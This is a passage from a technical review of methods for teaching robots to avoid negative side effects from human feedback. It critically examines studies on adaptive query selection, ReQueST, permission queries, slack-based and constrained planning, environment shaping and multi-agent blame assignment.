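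| Agent | Navigation | Vase | Box-pushing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full knowledge | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 |
| No learning | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 |
| Reward inference | 40.1 | 37.4 | 42.2 |
| Adaptive selection | 64.8 | 52.7 | 48.3 |

The researchers conclude that their method doesn't substantially affect task performance. That is hard to accept for navigation, where the cost was 79% higher than with no learning. Some of this increase comes from causing less damage, since even the fully informed agent's cost was 42% higher. But the robot's routes under the learned model had a cost 26% higher than the fully informed agent's, perhaps because the model predicted harm where there was none.

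The preprint has the same figures for the other three agents in these tasks, but lists a cost for adaptive selection of 49.2 in navigation and 63.0 in the vase task. The researchers changed the algorithm between the two versions, which may explain the difference. The difference may also be partly due to chance, as the standard error for navigation in the preprint was 13.7.

These tasks also have only two or three features, which makes them an easy test of how the robot chooses states. Navigation and the vase task each have three possible combinations of features, so a robot that uses three clusters and samples at least one state from each can cover every combination in its first round. In the preprint, more clusters generally improved the results, which suggests that covering all the combinations accounts for part of the benefit. A house with hundreds of combinations would better test whether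 the weights help.

### Does it help to mix formats?

The preprint also tested single formats and pairs of formats without adaptive selection. Corrections reduced side effects with the least feedback. Approval needed many more samples, with or without severity ratings, and combining the two versions didn't help much. Rankings and demonstrations were less effective on their own.

Approval and rankings worked much better when combined with corrections. The order mattered for demonstrations. In box-pushing, the robot did better with a small budget if demonstrations came before corrections, but in the vase task it did better if they came after. A designer could hardly have predicted this, which is a reason to let the robot choose as it goes along.

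All of these successful pairs include corrections, which already worked well alone. Mixing may therefore help mainly by sparing the person from supervising constantly, rather than by producing a better model. The preprint also used eye-tracking records from people playing Freeway, a video game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. It labelled an action acceptable if its outcome lay in the direction of the player's average gaze, thus treating looking as a sign of approval rather than worry.

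In *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning*, Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer (2025) add other kinds of feedback to people's ratings of a robot's actions. They compare this combination with ratings alone and with switching between kinds of feedback. Anand and Saisubramanian cite the study as evidence that combining kinds of feedback can improve learning further.

### Thirty people and a robot arm

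In a pilot study, 12 people gave feedback to an agent in a simulated grid. They reported that the agent asked intelligent questions about important states and that its behaviour improved.

The main study had 30 participants aged 18 to 72, most of whom had little experience with robots. They taught a real robot arm to carry a plush toy and a rigid box to two bins without hitting the objects on the table. A collision was a severe side effect if the box hit a fragile object, a mild one if the toy hit a fragile object or the box hit a sturdy one, and harmless if the toy hit a sturdy one.

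Participants first practised giving approval, corrections, rankings and demonstrations. They rated how likely they would be to answer in each format and how much effort it took. These ratings set the robot's values for $\psi$ and $C$. Each person then trained the arm with four methods, in an order that varied between participants, and watched it perform the task after each one. Workload ratings ran from 1 to 7 and competence ratings from 1 to 9. The table gives the averages, with standard errors in brackets.

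| Method | Side-effect penalty | Workload | Competence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive selection | 3.83 (1.21) | 2.34 (0.12) | 7.04 (0.32) |
| Reward inference | 5.00 (0.00) | 2.64 (0.19) | 6.68 (0.32) |
| Adaptive format, random states | 11.55 (1.57) | 2.26 (0.15) | 5.88 (0.32) |
| Adaptive states, demonstrations only | 10.50 (0.37) | 2.56 (0.19) | 5.88 (0.30) |

Choosing states at random roughly tripled the penalty, and so did restricting people to demonstrations. This result from real people is the best evidence that the choice of states and the choice of feedback format both matter. It is less informative about formats in general, because the fixed format was demonstrations, one of the weaker ones, and corrections might have been a tougher comparison.

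Adaptive selection's advantage over reward inference is uncertain. The difference in penalty is 1.17, slightly less than one standard error, and the researchers report no significance test. With reward inference, everyone's robot incurred the same penalty, equal to one mild collision in the simulations. With adaptive selection, the penalties had a standard deviation of about 6.6, larger than their average, so some people's robots must have done much worse than others'. An owner might prefer reward inference because its result is more predictable.

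The researchers also conclude that their method reduced workload, but the only significant difference in workload was between reward inference and the version with random states. Participants rated robots trained with adaptive selection as significantly more competent than those trained with either of its restricted versions, though not more than those trained with reward inference. On average, they rated the method 3.14 out of 7 for asking about the states they considered important and 3.79 for using formats they preferred, both below the middle of the scale.

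The method assumes that a person's willingness to answer in a given format never changes, but someone who happily corrects the arm ten times may be less willing after forty. The method also needs a finite list of states to cluster, and the researchers leave continuous movement to future work.

### Inventing situations for people to judge

Adaptive selection chooses from states already in the robot's model, but the robot may still have to put its arm next to a glass bowl to ask about it. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) avoid this with ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), which has people judge imagined behaviour.

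The agent first learns from recordings of earlier behaviour to predict how its surroundings respond to its actions. With this model, it can generate a trajectory that never happened, such as a car leaving the road. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and an ensemble of four neural networks learns to predict these labels.

The ensemble learns the task and the harms together, unlike the side-effect models in earlier sections. Each category has a fixed reward, and the predicted reward $\hat R$ is the average of these rewards, weighted by each category's probability. In one experiment, the rewards were 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. A step with a 5% chance of being good and a 15% chance of being unsafe therefore has a predicted reward of −1.45.

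The agent doesn't generate trajectories at random. It searches for trajectories $\tau$ that score highly on one of four measures, called acquisition functions:

- **Disagreement:** $J_u(\tau)$ is the average of $D_{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p)$ over all the networks and all the steps of the trajectory, where $p_i$ is the prediction of network $i$ for a step and $\bar p$ is the networks' average prediction for it.
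- **High predicted reward:** $J_+(\tau)=\sum_{(s,a,s')\in\tau}\hat R(s,a,s')$.
- **Low predicted reward:** $J_-(\tau)=-J_+(\tau)$.
- **Novelty:** $J_n(\tau)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{\tau'\in\mathcal D}d(\tau,\tau')$, the average distance $d$ from the trajectories $\mathcal D$ that already have labels.

The value measures disagreement between the networks, not the uncertainty in each network's prediction. If two networks give a step a 90% chance of being unsafe and two give it 10%, with the remaining probability on neutral, the value is 0.37. If all four give it 50%, the value is zero, even though each prediction is uncertain.

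Asking about situations with high predicted reward reveals behaviour that the networks wrongly predict to be good. In a simple navigation task, the agent's reward had risen as it moved up and to the right towards the goal. The networks extrapolated this trend and predicted even higher reward past the goal, so the first questions of this kind were about positions in the far corner. The simulated user labelled these positions neutral, which corrected the error before the agent acted on it. Asking about situations with low predicted reward collects examples of harm, which are rare in recordings of ordinary behaviour.

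An imagined trajectory can be so strange that nobody can judge it. The agent therefore maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p_\phi(\tau),$$

where $p_\phi(\tau)$ is the likelihood of the trajectory under its model of the surroundings. A high $\lambda$ keeps the trajectory realistic, and a low one lets the agent explore stranger cases. Neither extreme was always best. In a car-racing game, the researchers got the best results by allowing only trajectories that the model considered possible. In the navigation task, they had to drop the restriction.

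### When imagined situations help

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with agents that asked only about their own real behaviour in the training environment. A program gave all the labels. In the navigation task, the agent started far from a trap during training but close to it in the test. The agents that asked about real behaviour rarely came near the trap in training, so they learned nothing about it and failed 75% of the time in the test. ReQueST learned to classify every unsafe state correctly and never entered the trap.

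The researchers designed this task so that the rival agents would miss the trap, so we can't infer much from the size of the gap about how often this happens in practice. When they tested the agents from the same starting point as in training, ReQueST did no better than its rivals, and sometimes worse. The same was true in a handwritten-digit recognition task when the test digits were like those in training, whereas the usual test used digits the rivals hadn't asked about. Asking about imagined situations helped in these two tasks because the agent would later face situations unlike those in training. In the car-racing game, ReQueST did better even though training and test were alike, mostly because its rivals rarely asked about leaving the road.

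Choosing trajectories carefully accounts for only part of the benefit. An agent that drew its questions at random from the same model of the surroundings learned more slowly on the digits and in navigation, and did significantly worse in car racing. The most useful measure for choosing trajectories varied by task. Leaving out disagreement hurt on the digits and in navigation, while leaving out low predicted reward hurt most in car racing, where unsafe states were otherwise rare.

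The agent can ask only about situations that its model of the environment can generate. In the digit task, the researchers trained this model on all ten digits, including five that the comparison methods were never given. In the navigation task, they wrote the rules of movement by hand and let the agent ask about any position on the map. A robot whose recordings contain no wet paint could not use this method to generate a question about it.

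Making the recordings may also be dangerous. Reddy and colleagues mostly used random behaviour, which can lead an agent into states it should avoid. They suggest recording careful people instead, and argue that one set of recordings can serve many later tasks.

### ReQueST with real people

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues followed that suggestion in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). Their agent saw a three-dimensional arena through a simulated camera and had to eat three apples, one behind a gate. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

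Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena while trying to stay safe. The agent used about 10 million frames of this exploration to learn how the arena looks and changes. Another contractor watched short imagined clips and drew a curve for each, rating how good or bad each moment was from −1 to 1. The first 500 clips came from random actions. The agent then generated 200 more, half with the highest predicted reward and half with the lowest, so it used only two of the four original measures.

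The finished agent ate two apples on average. An agent trained by ordinary trial and error ate all three, but in its best case it fell off the edge over 900 times before learning not to. ReQueST reduced the number of falls during training by a factor of 3 to 20, depending on the size of the arena, and contractors' mistakes caused all the remaining falls.

The researchers then removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the process, including the human feedback. The agent was about as safe as before, so it didn't need examples of falls to avoid them. The contractor's low scores for positions near the edge were enough to keep it away.

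This works only if danger increases gradually. If a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, there is no "almost dropped" state to score. Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording plastic cups instead and hoping the model generalizes to porcelain.

The type of feedback also mattered. When the researchers replaced the curves with the three labels from 2019, the agent barely managed to eat one apple consistently. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the labels contained very few examples of success. The curves made nearly every clip useful because they rose as the agent approached an apple.

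People spent 160 hours exploring but only 10 hours drawing curves, so better questions could have saved at most 6% of their time. The agent's performance also stopped improving after roughly 250 curves. Drawing curves would take a larger share of people's time if the robot already had a good model of its surroundings. Without such a model, safe exploration takes more time, and few people may be able to do it for tasks such as flying a helicopter.

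### Asking what the robot may change

A robot can ask for permission instead of learning to predict harm. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) give the example of a person who tells a robot to turn off a switch. Doors, boxes and a carpet lie between the robot and the switch, and the robot doesn't know which of them it may disturb. By default, it assumes it may change only what the person has explicitly allowed, and finds the best plan within those limits. It can then ask whether some further change is acceptable.

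The best question to ask depends on how much the robot could lose by not knowing the answers to the others. Suppose the robot can ask one question and has three routes: one with a cost of 20 that changes nothing, one with a cost of 14 that moves a box, and one with a cost of 10 that crosses the carpet. The robot's regret is the extra cost of the route it takes compared with the lowest-cost route the person would have allowed.

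| Question | Answer | Route taken | Largest possible regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May I cross the carpet? | Yes | Carpet (10) | 0 |
| May I cross the carpet? | No | No change (20) | 6, if moving the box was allowed |
| May I move the box? | Yes | Box (14) | 4, if crossing the carpet was allowed |
| May I move the box? | No | No change (20) | 10, if crossing the carpet was allowed |

Asking about the carpet limits the regret to 6, while asking about the box could leave it at 10. The minimax-regret question is the one with the smallest worst-case regret, so the robot asks about the carpet. Checking every question quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. A short version of the paper, *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, reports an algorithm that provably finds the minimax-regret question. The algorithm was much faster than a more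 exhaustive search, and its questions were much better than those of the best known heuristic.

Sometimes the robot has no route that it knows to be safe. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, try to find a safe policy, or prove that none exists, with the fewest questions on average. Suppose there are only two routes. Both cross the carpet, and one also moves a box while the other scrapes a door. If the robot asks about the carpet first and the person says no, it can stop, because both routes are ruled out. If each change has an independent 50% chance of being acceptable, starting with the carpet takes 1.75 questions on average, and starting with the box takes at least 2.25.

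The algorithm for finding such questions builds on work about irreducible infeasible sets, which are sets of restrictions that can't all hold at once but could if any one were dropped. Here, forbidding the carpet alone blocks the task, and so does forbidding both the box and the door. The algorithm needed fewer questions than greedy heuristics and less computation than brute force.

Zhang and colleagues' robot needs far fewer answers than a side-effect model because it asks only about changes that affect its plan. Its default is also safer, because it won't scratch a sofa until someone gives permission, whereas a random forest with no labels for sofas could predict zero penalty for scratching one.

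But an owner can only allow or forbid all changes to a feature, and so can't permit one muddy footprint on the carpet but forbid twenty. The answers also don't generalise from one feature to another, so the robot can't infer from permission to move a box whether it may move a chair. Like the robot that Merker and colleagues built, this one can ask only about features it already represents.

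## How does the agent plan with the learned model?

After training its side-effect model, the agent has two numbers for every action, one for the time or other resources the action uses and one for the predicted penalty. These may have different units, such as seconds of travel and the price of cleaning a rug, so someone has to decide how much delay to accept to prevent a given amount of harm. Suppose the robot with the box can take one of three routes.

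| Route | Steps | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight across the rug | 10 | 40 |
| Over the corner of the rug | 12 | 30 |
| Around the rug | 14 | 0 |

### A weighted sum

The simplest plan is to multiply the penalty by a weight $w$, add it to the cost, and minimise the total:

$$\sum_t \big(c(s_t,a_t)+w\,\hat R_N(s_t,a_t)\big),$$

where $c$ is the cost of an action and $\hat R_N$ is its predicted penalty. The user sets only $w$, and any ordinary planner can do the rest. Impact penalties such as relative reachability have the same form, with $\beta$ as the weight.

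With a weight of 0.05, the three routes have weighted sums of 12, 13.5 and 14, so the robot takes the one with the lowest sum, straight across the rug. With any weight above 0.1, it goes around. No weight makes it choose the corner route, which has a lower sum than the straight route only if $w$ is above 0.2 and a lower sum than the detour only if $w$ is below 0.07. An owner who would accept two extra steps but not four can't get the twelve-step route by adjusting $w$. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib point out this general limitation of weighted sums in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015), and add that users find it hard to choose among the many possible trade-offs.

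A weight also doesn't limit the delay. At a weight of 0.8, the straight route has a combined cost of 42, so the robot would take a detour of almost 42 steps if it had no side effects, and a longer one if the rug were wider.

The adapted reachability penalty, which did poorly with a learned side-effect model and far better with a perfect one, also used a weighted sum. Saisubramanian and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.8 after trying values from 0.1 to 0.9. Their own planner did well with labels from the same kind of random query, so the labels were good enough for some planners. The researchers don't explain why the reachability penalty did worse. The weighted sum may be only part of the reason, because the penalty also measured harm differently, by comparing each action with doing nothing.

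### A lexicographic order with slack

A strictly lexicographic planner puts the task first and considers side effects only when choosing among routes that are equally good for the task. The robot would therefore still take the ten-step route.

Slack relaxes this order. The user sets it as an amount $\Delta$ in the task's own units. The agent finds the lowest expected cost of the task from its starting state, $V_1^*(s_0)$, and then looks for the policy $\pi$ with the lowest predicted penalty that satisfies

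$$V_1^\pi(s_0)-V_1^*(s_0)\le\Delta.$$

With a slack of 2, the robot can cross the corner of the rug, and with a slack of 4, it can go around the rug. The user doesn't have to specify how many seconds a given amount of dirt is equivalent to.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) provides some theoretical support for keeping two objectives separate. It identifies a condition under which no single reward number can represent a set of preferences, so the agent needs a two-dimensional reward. But this result concerns strict priorities, whereas an owner who grants slack is willing to trade some of one objective for the other.

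Wray and colleagues developed lexicographic planning with slack for cars that share the driving with a person. Their algorithm replaces the limit on the whole journey with a limit on each action. Let $Q_1(s,a)$ be the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then doing whatever is best for the task. The agent keeps only the actions

$$A_2(s)=\Big\{a:\;Q_1(s,a)-\min_{a'}Q_1(s,a')\le\eta\Big\},\qquad \eta=(1-\gamma)\Delta,$$

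and plans for the lowest penalty using those. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later costs count for less. A cost $t$ steps from now counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as the same cost now.

The factor $1-\gamma$ protects against the worst case, in which the agent loses the full $\eta$ at every step. Its total loss is then

$$\eta+\gamma\eta+\gamma^2\eta+\dots=\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}=\Delta,$$

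so it can never exceed the slack. Wray and colleagues note that designers can relax this strong bound in practice.

### How much slack does the agent need?

Saisubramanian and colleagues give an algorithm for finding the smallest slack that avoids all side effects:

1. Solve the task as usual and record its expected cost. For the robot, this is 10.
2. Disable every action that causes a side effect and solve the task again. The cost is now 14.
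3. Take the difference, which is 4.

If the task has no solution in step 2, the side effects are unavoidable and the algorithm returns an infinite slack. The user then has to choose the slack. The paper's tests used 15% of the task's cost because the computed slack was typically within that range when side effects were avoidable.

The algorithm doesn't check whether avoiding all harm is worth the delay. In an example from the paper, a slack of 50% removes every side effect, while 25% leaves a total penalty of 3. Many owners would accept that small penalty to save time. The researchers suggest a future version could show the user several plans with different amounts of slack, like the three routes in the table.

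The researchers tested agents with between 40% and 100% of the computed slack, after 7,000 queries or 100 episodes of exploration. As slack increased, the average penalty tended to fall, while the cost of the task hardly changed. They conclude that the computed slack values are reasonable.

The algorithm provably finds the smallest sufficient slack when the agent knows the true side-effect function and solves both planning problems exactly. A learned model can make the slack too large or too small. If the model wrongly predicts harm on one square of the fourteen-step route, and the next clean route takes twenty steps, the algorithm returns a slack of 10 and the robot takes six unnecessary steps.

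A missed harm is worse. If the model predicts no harm at the corner of the rug, the twelve-step route looks clean and the algorithm returns a slack of 2. The robot then dirties the corner, and correcting the model later won't let it switch to the clean route unless the robot also recomputes the slack. Planning makes such errors matter more, because a planner that minimises the predicted penalty will favour places where the model underestimates harm.

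A regression forest often predicts a small penalty where the true one is zero. If it predicts 0.1 for bare floor, step 2 disables every move and the task has no solution. A designer would need to set a cut-off below which a predicted penalty counts as zero, and this choice would affect the slack.

### Why a limit on each action can block the remedy

Srivastava and colleagues show the weakness of the per-action limit with a rug that the robot can cross safely if it first wraps the box. Wrapping costs 5, and the user allows a slack of 5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit for each action is

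$$\eta=(1-0.99)\times 5=0.05.$$

Wrapping exceeds this limit by a factor of 100, so the planner rules it out and the robot dirties the rug, even with a perfect model of the side effects. To allow wrapping, the user would have to set the slack to 500, which would leave almost no protection against delays.

The same problem affects ordinary detours. In the example with three routes, the slack algorithm returns 4. At a discount factor of 0.95, which Saisubramanian and colleagues used, each action may lose at most 0.2. But the first step sideways makes the shortest remaining journey two steps longer, because the robot has to come back. The planner therefore rejects that step, and the robot goes straight across the rug, even though this slack should have let it go around. Discounting the step costs as well changes these figures, but the sideways step still exceeds the limit by a factor of about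 ten.

The rule spreads the slack evenly over a journey that could go on forever, while most remedies have a large cost all at once. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein explain in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* that such local limits restrict the agent too much, and that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines other shortcomings of lexicographic methods in agents that learn by trial and error, and proposes fixes.

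Miura and colleagues keep the lexicographic order but apply the slack to the whole journey. Their planner first finds the lowest cost of the task, then minimises the second objective while limiting the total cost from the start. It uses heuristic search, which examines only the states that look relevant, so it can find the best policy without processing the whole state space.

The best policy may be a random one. Suppose the slack is 2 and the robot tosses a coin at the start of each trip, going straight across on heads and around on tails. It then averages 12 steps, which is within the slack, and a penalty of 20. Always crossing the corner also takes 12 steps, but the penalty is 30. Miura and colleagues prove that random policies can outperform every deterministic one in such problems.

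An owner may still prefer the predictable robot. With the coin, half the trips take 14 steps, two more than the owner agreed to, because the slack limits only the average trip length. Finding the best deterministic policy is possible but NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

### Capping how often each harm occurs

Srivastava and colleagues plan with constraints on both the task and the side effects. Their agent looks for the policy with the highest expected task reward $V^\pi$ (costs count as negative rewards), subject to

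$$V^*-V^\pi\le\Delta,\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(E_t=c;\pi)\le\alpha_c\quad\text{for each category }c.$$

Here $E_t$ is the category of side effect that occurs at time $t$, and $\alpha_c$ is the user's cap on the expected frequency of category $c$. A car's owner might set the cap at 0.2 for mild splashing and 0 for severe splashing.

The predictions come from the finite state controller, whose nodes summarise the route so far. For each controller node $u$, state $s$ and action $a$, the planner has an unknown $y(u,s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes $a$ in $s$ while the controller is in $u$. These numbers determine how often each harm occurs, and every condition on them is linear:

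$$\max_{y\ge 0}\;\sum_{u,s,a}r(s,a)\,y(u,s,a)\quad\text{subject to}$$

$$\sum_a y(u',s',a)=b_0(u',s')+\gamma\sum_{u,s,a}P(u',s'\mid u,s,a)\,y(u,s,a),$$

$$\sum_{u,s,a}y(u,s,a)\sum_{s'}P(u_\bot,s'\mid u,s,a)\,\omega(c\mid u,\sigma)\le\alpha_c,$$

$$V^*-\sum_{u,s,a}r(s,a)\,y(u,s,a)\le\Delta.$$

The equation for $u'$ and $s'$ ensures that the agent can be in a state only if it starts there, with probability $b_0$, or arrives from another state. The probability of arriving is $P(u',s'\mid u,s,a)=T(s,a,s')\,\delta(u'\mid u,\sigma)$, the chance that the world moves to $s'$ times the chance that the controller moves to $u'$ after observation $\sigma$. The condition with $\alpha_c$ adds up the chances that a route ends at the terminal node $u_\bot$ with harm of category $c$. The last condition is the slack constraint.

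A standard solver can find the best values of $y$. For the driving grid, with 450 states, seven nodes and eight actions, there are 25,200 unknowns. The agent then chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a\mid u,s)=\frac{y(u,s,a)}{\sum_{a'}y(u,s,a')}.$$

Because the slack is a single limit on the total, the robot can spend all of it on wrapping the box.

Discounting loosens the caps because the controller assigns a category only at the end of a route. With a discount factor of 0.99, harm on a thirty-step drive counts as $0.99^{29}$, or about 0.75, so a cap of 0.1 would allow harm on 13% of such drives. The main tests used a cap of zero, which discounting doesn't affect.

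The three methods differ in what they minimise and what they ask of the user.

| Method | The planner minimises | Limits | The user sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | Task cost plus weighted penalty | None | A weight |
| Lexicographic | Predicted penalty | Loss on the task | Slack |
| Constrained | Task cost | Loss on the task and frequency of each harm | Slack and a cap for each category |

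The constrained method gives the user the most control, but if no policy can satisfy all the limits, the planner returns none. A lexicographic planner can always fall back on the original policy. The constrained method's limits also apply only to the harm that the controller predicts, so they are only as reliable as its predictions.

### Do the experiments of 2022 and 2023 agree?

Srivastava and colleagues compared their constrained planner with a lexicographic one on 15-by-15 grids, with caps of zero. They first tested immediate side effects, which both planners can represent. The constrained planner used a learned controller with four nodes, while the lexicographic planner had a perfect model of the harm. The table gives the average share of 10,000 simulated runs in which a side effect occurred.

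| Planner | Slack | Box-pushing | Driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original policy | – | 0.9700 | 1.0000 |
| Lexicographic, perfect model | 15% | 0.9735 | 1.0000 |
| Lexicographic, perfect model | 20% | 0.9715 | 1.0000 |
| Lexicographic, perfect model | 25% | 0.9688 | 1.0000 |
| Constrained, learned controller | 15% | No solution | 0.0005 |
| Constrained, learned controller | 20% | 0 | 0.0005 |
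| Constrained, learned controller | 25% | 0 | 0.0005 |

The lexicographic planner did no better than an agent that ignored side effects. The per-action limit can explain why it failed in driving. Slowing down for a puddle adds one unit of cost, which the planner permits only if the slack is at least 100. The longest direct journey on the grid takes 28 moves, so a slack of 25% is far too small.

The constrained planner had similar success with history-dependent side effects. It again found no solution for box-pushing at 15% slack, but caused no mild or severe harm in any other test.

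These results are hard to reconcile with those of Saisubramanian and colleagues, who found in 2022 that lexicographic planning greatly reduced side effects in the same two domains. The setups differed in several ways.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discount factor | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Slack for avoidable harm | Computed by the slack algorithm | 15%, 20% or 25% of the task's optimal value |
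| Measure of harm | Average penalty | Share of runs with a side effect |
| Cost of actions in box-pushing | 1 each | 1 for moves, 2 to pick up the box, 5 to wrap it |
| Runs per result | 100 | 10,000 |

The discount factor alone does not explain the difference. With a discount factor of 0.95, the car would still need a slack of 20 to slow down for one puddle, but the slack algorithm typically returned no more than 15% of the task's cost. Under the per-action limit, the car could have avoided splashing only where a dry route was almost as short.

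The measure of harm could hide a partial improvement. A robot that pushes the box over one square of rug instead of four reduces its penalty by 75%, but the 2023 test would count both outcomes as failures. The 2022 planner also used a lexicographic variant of LAO*, a heuristic search algorithm, and the researchers don't say whether they relaxed the limit on each action. Running both planners on the same problems and reporting both measures would help settle the question. Until then, the 2022 results are good evidence that the labels were useful, but they only weakly support the per-action rule as a safe way to use them.

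### Rearranging the room

If the rug covers the whole floor, no plan can keep it clean. A lexicographic planner can only minimize the predicted damage within its slack, and a constrained planner with caps of zero returns no plan. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) have a person change the room instead.

The robot first plans for its task alone and shows the person a few sample journeys. If these cause more harm than the person tolerates, the person considers a list of possible changes and picks the change $\omega$ with the highest utility:

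$$U(\omega)=N_{\text{before}}-N_{\text{after}}-C(\omega),$$

where $N$ is the penalty for the robot's side effects and $C$ is the cost of making the change. Suppose the robot pushes the box over four squares of a twenty-square rug, with a penalty of 5 for each. In the experiments, a protective sheet cost 0.2 per square and removing the rug cost 0.4. The sheet therefore has a utility of $20-0-4=16$ and removal has a utility of 12, so the person lays the sheet.

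The robot then plans again in the changed room. If it can no longer complete its task within the slack, or if the harm has not decreased, the person rejects that change and tries another. The result is never worse than the original room as long as the person judges the robot's policy and its harms correctly. But the harm may still exceed the person's tolerance if no change on the list reduces it enough or if the effective ones cost too much. A sheet also has the advantage of leaving the robot's route unchanged, whereas blocking access to the rug would lead to a new route that might cause harm elsewhere.

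In simulated box-pushing with no slack, at most five sample journeys were enough to find a change that avoided the harm. The researchers also tested feedback with and without a predictive model. Without the model, using feedback was no better than ignoring the harm, because the robot replaced each disapproved action with another that could be just as bad. Adding the model reduced the harm, which is direct evidence that generalising from feedback is useful. However, adding a model didn't help in the 2022 version of this test.

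People may be willing to help in this way. In surveys by Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, each with 180 valid responses, 74% of participants said they would lay a protective sheet for a household robot, and 92.5% said they would install a sensor that slows a self-driving car at potholes. Just over 60% of the willing participants in each survey said they would pay for these themselves, at $10 for the sheet and $50 for the sensor. The purchases were hypothetical, however, and the sensor arguably changes the car more than its surroundings.

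A change to the environment can also help many agents at once. The researchers tested between 10 and 300 cars and added up the reduction in harm across them. Shaping substantially reduced total harm as the number of cars grew. However, if lowering the speed limit and filling the potholes remove the same harm, the formula always ranks lowering the limit higher, because the researchers set its cost at 0.5 per pothole and the cost of filling at 2. The formula leaves out the time drivers lose, which matters only if the delay exceeds a car's slack.

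Shaping can address history-dependent harms and harms that the robot has no features to represent, because the robot doesn't have to learn anything about them. But someone has to supervise the robot, recognise the harm and have permission to make the change. A tenant can lay a sheet but probably can't replace the floor. Saisubramanian and colleagues also warn that a change that helps one robot may hinder another robot or a different task later.

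### Dividing the blame among several robots

Robots can cause harm together that none of them would cause alone. If one warehouse robot carries a large shelf through a narrow corridor, people can still get past, but several robots doing this will block the way, so the penalty depends on what all the robots are doing. If 25 robots can each be in any of 100 places, there are $100^{25}$ combinations of positions, far too many to plan for jointly.

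In *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024) divide the joint penalty so that each robot can plan separately. A central monitor calculates the penalty for the robots' combined plans, using a penalty function that is either built in or learned from human feedback. It then evaluates what each robot could have done differently by varying only the features that affect the harm and that the robot controls, such as the size of its shelf.

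If $R_N(s)$ is the joint penalty and $R_N^*$ the highest possible one, robot $i$ receives the share

$$B_i(s)=\frac{b_i(s)}{\sum_j b_j(s)}\,R_N(s),\qquad b_i(s)=\tfrac12\Big(R_N^*+\epsilon+R_N(s)-\min_{s'}R_N(s')\Big).$$

The minimum is the lowest joint penalty that robot $i$ could have achieved by changing its own part, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose three robots are in the corridor, two with large shelves and one with a small shelf. The joint penalty is 6, out of a possible 10. Either robot with a large shelf could have reduced it to 3 by carrying a small shelf instead. The third robot's only alternative was to carry a large shelf, which would have raised the penalty to 8. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the values of $b_i$ are 6.5, 6.5 and 4, so the robots receive penalties of about 2.3, 2.3 and 1.4.

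The third robot made its best available choice but still gets almost a quarter of the blame. Adding $R_N^*$ prevents negative shares but also makes the shares more equal than the robots' contributions. Rustagi and Saisubramanian say only that robots already doing their best receive smaller penalties than the others, which is true here.

Each robot now plans with its own penalty as the second objective. But the monitor has assigned blame only for situations in the original plans, and the robots may cause new harm when they change their routes. The researchers therefore train a model on the assigned penalties to predict each robot's penalty in other situations. For the warehouse, the model's inputs are the size and status of the shelf and whether the robot is in a corridor. In one version, the training data also include the alternatives that the monitor considered.

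The researchers tested the method in the warehouse, in a kitchen, and with underwater robots that can damage coral when several carry chemical samples nearby. With 25 robots, it reduced harm without changing every robot's plan. In further tests with varying numbers of robots, only the half assigned the most blame replanned, and the method consistently outperformed the alternatives. The version with the extra training data took about 6 minutes for 100 underwater robots, 19 minutes for the warehouse and nearly five hours for the kitchen.

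Another test used two real robots on a map where some harm was inevitable. The share of harmful states that the robots encountered fell from 40.33% to 10.33%. A simpler rule for assigning blame, adapted from earlier work, reduced it only to 38.86%. The difference is large, but it comes from one map and two robots.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian calculated the joint penalty with a formula in simulation, so those experiments don't show how well the method handles mistakes in human feedback. People would also have more to judge than with a single robot, and Saisubramanian presents the monitor as an alternative to relying on people to discover the harms of every possible interaction. The robots also plan with the lexicographic algorithm that limits each action separately, so a robot might be unable to wait outside the corridor for a few steps, even if waiting would keep the way clear.

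## Does a model learned in one environment hold in another?

Suppose a rug covers the whole hallway of the first house and no other room has one. The owner disapproves when the robot pushes the box along the hallway and approves everywhere else. At least three rules fit these judgements, but their predictions differ for a second house with a bare hallway and a rug in the lounge.

| Square | Penalise rugs | Penalise hallways | Penalise rugs in hallways |
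| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First house: rug in the hallway | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| First house: bare floor elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second house: rug in the lounge | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Second house: bare hallway | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If people mind dirty rugs, a robot that has learned to avoid hallways will dirty the lounge rug and take pointless detours around the hallway. More labels from the first house won't help, because the three rules give the same prediction for every square there.

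When a random forest receives both the surface and the room, training can't establish which one matters, because either feature separates the labels perfectly. If the trees break the tie at random, about half will split on the surface and half on the room. Their average prediction is then about 5 for both the lounge rug and the bare hallway, so the robot will rate a harmful route the same as a harmless one of equal length.

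### Feedback as a limit on the weights

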